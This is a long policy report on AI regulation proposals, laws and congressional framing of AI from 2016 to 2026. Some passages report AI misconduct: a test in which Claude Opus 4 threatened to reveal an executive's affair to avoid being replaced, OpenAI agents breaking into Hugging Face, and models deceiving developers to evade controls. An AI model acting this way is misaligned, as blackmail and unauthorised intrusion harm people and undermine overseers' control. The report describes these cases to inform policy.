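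The other witnesses in May disagreed about how much to regulate. Gary Marcus of New York University wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines, and an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

In July, Amodei recommended compulsory safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and again before release, covering national security risks first. He suggested that NIST oversee them. He also wanted strict cybersecurity rules for how companies store their models, and tighter control of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Keeping chips from rivals would give the United States time to impose standards on its own companies without losing its lead. He warned that the tests might slow AI development substantially, but said this "may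 be a necessary outcome".

Bengio went further at the same hearing. He proposed licensing companies and people with access to highly capable systems, and registering any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Independent auditors would examine the systems, and criminal law would prohibit those with dangerous capabilities. A treaty and a United Nations agency, like the one for nuclear energy, would spread the rules worldwide.

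Russell (2023) wanted a new agency to license developers and register their systems. Companies would have to immediately withdraw any model that copied itself or broke into other computers. Russell also suggested building chips that run only software signed by an authorised producer, because policing the spread of software seemed essentially impossible.

Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a safety test that would stop only the systems that threaten human survival, which is the main difficulty with licensing. A law that requires developers to prove a model is safe becomes a ban if no accepted proof exists, while a regulator that tests only for listed misbehaviour may pass a dangerous model. Russell thought developers should carry the burden of proof anyway, as makers of aircraft and medicines do, and wrote that if they couldn't meet it, "so be it". Amodei proposed paying for research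 on testing at the same time, which is more practical but doesn't settle what the regulator should do until that research succeeds.

### Whistleblowers, liability and limits on computing

On 17 September 2024 the same subcommittee heard from four former insiders. Hendrix lists them as William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI; Helen Toner, who had sat on its board; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris. Saunders and Toner asked for legal protection for employees who report dangers. American whistleblower law mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. OpenAI had also made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their shares. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after the press reported it.

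Two years later, at the hearing on rogue AI agents, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University asked senators to consider strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take such care. Liu reported that Ohm wanted strict liability when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, partly because criminal laws usually require proof of human intent. Arnold, in an earlier statement published by Chuck Schumer's office, had recommended strict liability for infrastructure attacks and for harm from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Congress had already imposed strict liability for releases of hazardous chemicals.

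Strict liability gives a company a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a $5 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The safeguard saves an average of $10 million a year, so a company that must pay for every accident will buy it, even if no court would have called the company careless for going without it. But no company can pay more than it owns. One with $10 billion in assets has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one, so liability works worst for the catastrophes that worried Bengio. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

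Ohm's rule might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted the hearing, because nobody was injured and the site may not count as critical infrastructure. Existing law may still apply. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers but did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

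Kokotajlo asked for more openness about AI companies as well as the limit on computing power for automating research. Cutting that computing power from about half of a company's total to 10% would be a fivefold reduction. If the company's total grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI found sales of AI chips growing, the amount available for this research would return to its old level after about 21 months. The limit would therefore delay automation considerably but not prevent it.

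| Proposal | Who would enforce it | When it would apply | Penalty named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | New agency | Development and release, above a capability threshold | Loss of licence |
| Amodei, July 2023 | NIST | During training and before release | No release for a model that fails |
| Bengio, July 2023 | National regulators under a treaty | Before training, before release and afterwards | Criminal penalties |
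| Russell, July 2023 | New agency | Before release, and whenever a model misbehaves | Withdrawal from the market, possibly fines |
| Saunders and Toner, September 2024 | Courts and regulators | When an employer punishes an employee for a report | Legal claims against the employer |
| Ohm, September 2026 | Courts | After injury, death or infrastructure damage | Damages without proof of fault |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | Federal government | Immediately | None |

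### Altman's change of position

On 8 May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light federal framework and said 50 sets of state rules would be a heavy burden. His main reason was competition with China. He said the American lead was not large and the country needed to move quickly to keep it.

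Altman had changed his position, because in his written testimony in 2023 he recommended licensing or registration for both "development and release" of models. A defender could say that licensing a developer differs from approving each product, but his 2023 recommendation was not limited to licensing developers.

Circumstances had changed too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, and President Trump took office promising less regulation. Critics replied that OpenAI had resisted binding rules long before then. Eight days after the 2023 hearing, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI Act, a remark he soon withdrew. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Saunders and Kokotajlo then complained in an open letter that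 Altman, their former boss, kept calling for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill.

China's own approval system weakens the argument about China. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. The reviews concentrate on political content and aren't the safety tests Amodei wanted. Still, DeepSeek caught up under that system, so approval before release doesn't have to be disastrous for a country's AI industry, though a slower or stricter system could be.

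By autumn 2026 Altman had changed his position again. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) listed Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk among the technology leaders at odds with Trump, who was resisting calls for more government oversight. Kokotajlo told senators that all three had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but hadn't yet meaningfully done so.

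### Would licensing protect the biggest companies?

Much of the cost of complying with a licensing law doesn't depend on a company's size. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with $40 million spends 50%. Large companies can also spare the staff to help write the standards, and a regulator that relies on their expertise may come to share their view of what is reasonable.

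Developers of downloadable models would have the most to lose. Bengio wanted only licence holders to have access to the most advanced models and their source code. That would end open release of those models and remove an important source of cheap competition. He argued that a developer can't recall a model once anyone can copy it, and that people can cheaply retrain it for harmful purposes.

Supporters of licensing answer that a high threshold would exempt almost everyone, and that a business that spends $100 million on one training run can afford the legal costs. Russell noted that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet about 50,000 new restaurants still open every year. Bengio also anticipated the problem and proposed that a substantial share of the licensed organisations have a duty to serve the public.

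These answers are convincing for the thousands of companies that build products on other people's models, but less so for a new company that wants to train a frontier model itself, such as Anthropic in 2021. Licensing would probably protect established developers somewhat, and legislators would have to weigh that against the harm it might prevent. OpenAI's record doesn't settle what its motive was. Its opposition to the California bill is odd if it wanted regulation to protect its position, but it may have wanted only rules that it had helped to write.

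### Congress and the White House

The clearest documented link between this testimony and a bill concerns liability. Section 230, which shields websites from liability for their users' posts, might also have covered AI companies. In the hearing record published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Richard Blumenthal recalled that witnesses at two earlier hearings had said the shield should not apply to AI. "Based on that feedback", he said, he and Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to remove it for AI. The testimony came before the bill, the provision matches the witnesses' advice and a sponsor credited them, so the bill meets every part of the test for influence except becoming law. Hawley tried to pass it without a vote in December 2023, and Senator Ted Cruz objected.

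Blumenthal and Hawley's framework of September 2023 included licensing by an independent body, and Blumenthal credited witnesses for that too. Two years later the senators introduced a bill closer to Amodei's advice than to Altman's. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

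President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a federal testing rule. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and to share their safety test results. It didn't let officials block a model's release, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The government did more about chips, though Amodei's testimony can't have prompted the first controls. The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, nine months before he spoke, and it tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Amodei had presented chip controls as a way to make strict domestic testing feasible, but the United States adopted the controls without the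 testing and then loosened them.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but it has also not become law. The bill aims to do what the insiders advised, but Grassley had already questioned OpenAI about its employee agreements in August 2024, the month before the insiders testified.

Congress has also considered stopping states from acting. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A House subcommittee then held a hearing, the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026), whose subtitle, "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?", shows that California worried members most. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

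### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would have judged the risk first, and the state attorney general could have sued them. Bengio and Russell publicly supported the bill, but there is no documented link between it and their Senate testimony.

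Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection was reasonable, but it could also have justified a wider law. A year later he signed SB 53, which had a similar compute threshold and much lighter duties.

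| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Models above 10^26 calculations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, ability to shut down, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| California SB 53, in force January 2026 | Models above 10^26 calculations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Published safety plan, report at release, incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation |
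| New York RAISE Act, due in force January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, stricter duties for general-purpose models | Models above 10^25 calculations, by presumption | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 has a documented link to a former witness, though not to testimony. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had testified to Congress in 2018. The group's report recommended openness, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, said he had expanded the bill to follow the report.

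The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. The former insiders had asked for much the same, but SB 1047 already contained whistleblower protections before they testified. Employees in other roles get less protection, so a programmer who came across a problem by chance might not qualify.

SB 53 also has a gap on loss of control, because its definition of such an incident requires death or injury. An escape that hurts nobody counts only in other circumstances, such as when the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

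New York also scaled back its bill. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and signed it that December.

### The European Union

On paper, the EU's AI Act imposes the strictest duties of these laws. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. If training a model takes more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, but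 they have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

These duties resemble Amodei's proposals, except that a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission can restrict or withdraw it afterwards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for the act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not for the main duties for general-purpose models.

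Russell and Bengio had more direct influence as advisers on the European rules than as witnesses before the Senate. Russell wrote in his testimony that he had given the act's early drafters extensive analysis and had spoken to committees of the European Parliament. Bengio later helped lead the drafting of the code of practice on how developers can comply.

### Canada and Britain

In his 2023 Senate testimony, Bengio cited Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as a model. The act was part of Bill C-27, which the government had introduced in June 2022. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, and prison for individuals. Bengio liked the act because it would set broad aims and leave the details to regulations, which ministers could update as the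 technology changed.

Critics disliked it for the same reason. The original bill left even the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so members of Parliament couldn't tell what they were voting for. Bengio testified to a House of Commons committee in Ottawa in February 2024 and urged members to pass the bill quickly, even if it was imperfect. He also wanted the most powerful systems registered at once, without waiting for the other regulations. The bill died in committee when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The next government put more emphasis on adoption than on regulation.

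British legislators heard the opposite advice and at first gave it themselves. Witnesses to the Lords inquiry of 2017–18 disagreed about whether existing laws were enough. The committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields. The government agreed in its published reply, which documents a link between the committee's advice and government policy, but the advice may have had little influence if ministers already preferred not to legislate.

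The Conservative government kept this approach in its 2023 white paper, which gave regulators five principles and no new powers. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, MPs were still asking witnesses whether the law should require safety tests before release. The AI Security Institute tests models, but it relies on the companies' cooperation. The Lords' advice was sensible for the narrow AI of 2018, but they qualified it with the words "at this stage", and ministers have been slow to reconsider it.

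### The bills of 2026

Rules that apply only at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. Several later proposals cover what companies do before release.

In late July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would also let the government order an emergency shutdown, according to *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Russell had recommended a compulsory off switch three years earlier, but no documented link connects his testimony to the bill. Lieu said the attacks by AI agents made the bill urgent.

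Liability has attracted more bills than any other remedy. In September 2025, Senator Dick Durbin introduced *S. 2937* (2025), which has sections on the liability of both AI developers and the businesses that deploy AI systems. *Senate Bill Would Allow Claims Against AI Cos* (Field, 2025) explained that the bill would treat AI as a product, so that consumers could sue over harm as they can over a faulty car. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat published a draft in October 2026 to make suits against developers easier. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic risks the same day.

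Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill around 1 October that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. At his hearing the day before, Hawley had summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he used the hearing to promote legislation he was already planning, so Ohm's testimony probably did not inspire the bill. The same report noted that Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

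Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most drastic bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

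*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, has a serious weakness in its definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, and some of the best models of 2026 may already meet it. A court might have to decide whether the law banned products that millions of people were using. A definition based on particular abilities, such as resisting shutdown, would be easier to apply, and the bill already directs the new department to monitor for such abilities.

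Amodei made a more moderate proposal in November, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks and accept testing by outside evaluators working inside their laboratories, and the government could block dangerous training. He had asked in 2023 for tests that could stop a release, and he now also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a new generation normally took six months, the wait would extend that to eight or nine months and slow progress by a quarter to a third.

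David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the same objection that had been made to Altman's licences. Kokotajlo had already suggested a way to test that suspicion. Rules that restrain the leading companies would slow those companies' own progress towards automated research, while rules that only keep out competitors would not.

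## How the description of AI changed between 2016 and 2026

The most prominent framing of AI in Congress, meaning what speakers presented AI as, changed at least four times between 2016 and 2026. Legislators who think of AI as a danger to human survival tend to discuss licences and shutdown switches, while those who think of it as a race with China tend to discuss chips and power stations.

### Five framings in ten years

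From 2016 to 2018, most witnesses described AI as a useful tool built for one task at a time, and as a research field in which the United States could fall behind. Hurd and Kelly, for example, supported their 2018 request for research money by forecasting that China would soon be spending more. In 2019, two House committees turned to discrimination and deception. Joy Buolamwini presented error rates for darker-skinned women at one hearing, and three weeks later Adam Schiff played a cloned voice at the other.

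Richard Blumenthal began the Senate hearing of May 2023 much as Schiff had, with a statement that AI had written and read in an imitation of his voice. According to *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the harms he listed included disinformation, housing discrimination and voice cloning, so his framing was still close to that of 2019. But ten weeks later, witnesses warned the same subcommittee about biological attacks and loss of control.

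In spring 2025 the main subject became competition with China. National Law Review's *AI Updates* (2025) describes four hearings in just over two weeks, two of them on powering AI data centres. At another, witnesses compared the pursuit of AGI to the nuclear arms race. By June 2026 the subject was changing again, to AI agents that act on their own. That month's House hearing on cybersecurity, transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), had "Agentic AI" in its title. In September Josh Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI".

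Older descriptions of AI persisted alongside the newer ones. Legislators in both countries had asked about Skynet in 2016. In June 2023, five weeks after Blumenthal played his cloned voice, Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, called AI "a generational opportunity". At a House hearing in September 2025, Representative Nancy Mace compared competition over AI to the space race, according to CADE's *US lawmakers debate promise and risks of artificial intelligence*. At the same hearing, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, warned about biased hiring software and scams with cloned voices, and another witness warned that AI might soon help design its successors.

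Two meetings in spring 2026 described AI in very different ways. On 3 March Senator Ted Budd chaired a Commerce subcommittee hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1 reported that three of the four witnesses came from industry and presented AI as a way to fill labour shortages and save lives. One, from Siemens, said that industrial AI had halved machine downtime. The fourth witness, Mark Muro of Brookings, returned to the concerns of 2016 and pointed out that the United States had missed its goal of doubling AI research funding.

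Six weeks later, on 16 April, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a reposted news story, describes members taking turns to list their fears. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". John McGuire, another Republican, worried about nearly the opposite, that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank ITIF, told them, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Eric Burlison, however, praised a company's automated factories as the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen.

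### June 2025: two framings in one room

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, set up to study competition with China, held a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), begins with the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, who told members, "We are in a new Cold War". The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, showed a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. He then played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and described it as humanity's last fight against "a rogue AI army". He did not want anyone, American or Chinese, to release AGI until people knew it was safe.

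Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official working for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told members of Congress that the country was in two races, one with China for commercial, military and political advantage and one to superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" because people might lose control of a superintelligent system whichever country built it. For the first race, he wanted Congress to stop chip smuggling, citing an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced AI chips into China the previous year. For the second, he wanted a classified programme to test for loss of control, and narrow talks with China about limits if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

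Jack Clark, who had testified about deepfakes for OpenAI in 2019, now represented Anthropic. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) combined the two races into one argument, calling winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because the country also had to get safety right. He thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. That period isn't over yet, and even once it is, the claim that such AI "could be buildable" would be hard to prove wrong.

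Clark's main example of danger was a test of Anthropic's own model. Researchers had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, and concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

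The blackmail test alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the model was American. As further evidence, Clark told members that the Chinese company DeepSeek made no safety interventions beyond checking that its models followed Communist Party doctrine. In his more exact written testimony, he said DeepSeek's updated model refused to answer 4 of 24 worrying questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. The difference is large, but the Claude models still answered about half the questions. Clark's confidence about managing the problem in the United States looks less justified since July 2026, when an American company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

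Both framings support controls on chip exports, since fewer chips slow a rival and limit how many developers can build dangerous systems. But they conflict over speed. Representative Dusty Johnson said that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values". Clark answered that seat belts and airbags had helped carmakers sell more cars and that AI companies had so far seen no trade-off. Johnson then asked Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. Mahnken replied "Absolutely" and said he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk, which was at best partly right, given China's security reviews of chatbots.

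Clark's comparison with cars works for faults that customers notice, but less well for a danger that falls mostly on other people or a test that delays a release by months. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi accused him of playing down what Anthropic knew. When a member asked whether safety testing should be compulsory, Clark said it was too early and that experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. His colleague Dario Amodei had asked senators for compulsory tests two years before. A defender could say that a committee on China was more likely to listen to a safety argument if the witness also talked about winning. Clark's safety argument did get members' attention. Neal Dunn, a Republican, told him "I am not sure I feel a lot better" after hearing about the blackmail test.

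### Counting mentions, topics and framings

Most measurements show how much legislators talked about AI, which is easier to measure than how they described it. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the best-known figures in its yearly AI Index, but HAI has changed what it counts.

For Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), Bloomberg Government searched congressional documents for AI keywords. It found 173 pieces of legislation, 70 committee reports and 243 Congressional Research Service reports from 2019 and 2020, more than three times the total for the previous two years. Half of the 486 documents came from Congress's research staff rather than from members or committees.

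Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) searched the legislative records of 75 countries and territories for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 1,889 mentions in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the number in 2016. Spain had the most in 2024, with 314. Spain also had the most over the whole period, followed by the United Kingdom with 710. The researchers counted at most one mention per sitting. This keeps one long debate from distorting the total, but the number can't rise any further in a legislature where AI already comes up at every sitting.

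The policymaking section of the latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), instead counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The researchers also sorted the witnesses by subject. In the House, 49 spoke at hearings on national security and defence, and 20 at hearings on users' risks and rights. But the largest group in both chambers, 113 witnesses, falls under "general AI governance", which could include any framing. A subject label can also hide a disagreement. For example, the June 2025 hearing belongs under national security, although much of Beall's testimony was about losing control of AI.

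Chamber of Progress used AI to sort the testimony from 28 hearings by topic for *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023). The group reported that members of Congress began the year with deepfake clips and talk of a new federal agency, and ended it looking at specific harms and remedies, sector by sector. Republicans were far more likely to raise China and competitiveness, while Democrats more often raised discrimination, misinformation and jobs.

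Chamber of Progress is a technology industry group, though it says its corporate partners have no vote on its positions. It had also taken part in the debate it was measuring. The group's *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots* says it wrote to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023 to draw attention to AI's benefits. Companies that opposed licensing would have welcomed its finding that Congress had moved on from the idea of a new agency, but that finding overlooks Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing proposal of September 2023. Its finding of a difference between the parties is more believable because the group had less to gain from it.

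Counting topics doesn't capture how speakers frame them. One member may say that safety rules would hand China the lead, and another that racing China makes safety rules urgent, yet both use nearly the same words. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (Kubli, 2025) proposes a way to distinguish such framings and applies it to European Parliament debates on AI. A language model first summarises each sentence, then suggests framings, such as AI's benefits, its risks or its effect on work. Researchers merge or discard these suggestions, and the model uses the final list to classify the text. This should pick up meaning that a keyword search misses. But the results depend on which framings the researchers keep, so two teams could get different counts from the same debate.

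### Why the framing changed

Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different about timing.

If new capabilities drive changes in how AI is described, the description should change soon after a striking new model appears, whoever runs the committees. The timing of events after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 fits this explanation well. The number of witnesses rose sevenfold between 2022 and 2023, and mentions of AI in committee reports rose from about 74 in 2021–22 to 136 in 2023–24. In June 2023, Chuck Schumer spoke of a "moment of revolution" and said that ordinary committee hearings weren't enough, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023).

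But ChatGPT explains how much attention AI received better than it explains how AI was framed. Lucas cited it as evidence of an opportunity, while Blumenthal used similar technology to demonstrate a threat. The China framing shows this even more clearly, because members were reacting to where DeepSeek's R1 model came from at least as much as to what it could do. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and on 8 April a House subcommittee held a hearing about the company, which Hendrix transcribed. According to Clark's written testimony, R1 was about six months behind the best American models on Anthropic's security tests.

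If incidents drive the changes, a new framing should appear within weeks or months of some harm, and not before. Hawley's hearing fits, since he called it because of the attack on Hugging Face and held it 11 weeks afterward. But Crane had asked about "our own destruction" three months before the attack, and the hearing on agentic AI also preceded it. Many members at the April roundtable were worried about a new capability rather than an incident, because Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that was so able at hacking that only selected customers were given it. The catastrophe framing of 2023 fits this explanation worst, since no AI disaster had happened.

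Party control should affect how committees describe AI most just after an election changes it, and committees with different chairs should describe AI differently at the same time. Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, and within six months its committees held the hearings on facial recognition and deepfakes. In June 2023 the Republican-led House Science, Space, and Technology Committee announced a hearing on how the government could "advance AI in a trustworthy and beneficial manner", while a Democrat was running the Senate hearings on AI's dangers. The chair's purpose can matter as much as party, since a committee whose job is to study China will hear about China.

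The rules for choosing witnesses also help explain why old framings survive, because the minority party can invite witnesses who use a framing the committee chair has dropped. Turner Lee, who raised bias in September 2025, was the minority party's witness, according to the House Oversight Committee record.

Party doesn't explain the change in 2026. Budd and Hawley are both Republicans, and they held very different hearings in the same Senate less than seven months apart. Hawley's personal interest explains the subject of his hearing, but he had been questioning AI companies since 2023, so the attack, not his interest, explains the date.

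If lobbying drives the changes, framings that suit companies should spread as companies gain access to lawmakers. Leach argues that this happened in Blumenthal's hearings. Stanford HAI's figures for all congressional hearings on AI provide a rough check.

| Share of witnesses | Academia | Industry | Government | Other, including nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 26% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
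| 2019–20 | 35% | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| 2021–22 | 19% | 28% | 25% | 28% |
| 2023–24 | 25% | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| 2025 | 15% | 37% | 10% | 38% |

Industry's share barely changed when the framing turned to catastrophe, but it rose by ten percentage points when the framing turned to China. The China framing was also useful to companies in spring 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on enforcing state AI laws. By then, Sam Altman had turned against government approval of new models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told a House subcommittee that Europe wanted to "destroy America's winning model" and that some American policymakers were copying its rules. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer (2025) counted more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months.

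These dates are consistent with lobbying but don't prove it. A chair who already thinks of AI as a race will invite more companies, so the framing could have caused the change in witnesses. Companies also wanted different things from the China framing. Clark used it to ask for tighter controls on chips, while the chipmaker Nvidia had argued that such controls would hurt its growth. Legislators often raised the most frightening possibilities themselves, as with Skynet in 2016, the *Matrix* clip in 2025, and Crane's question in 2026. Stronger evidence of lobbying would be a dated meeting or briefing paper whose wording a member later repeated at a hearing.

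The dates fit best if new models and incidents mainly determine when Congress pays attention to AI, and committee chairs mainly determine what it then hears. But there are so few changes to explain that a different combination of these causes could fit almost as well.
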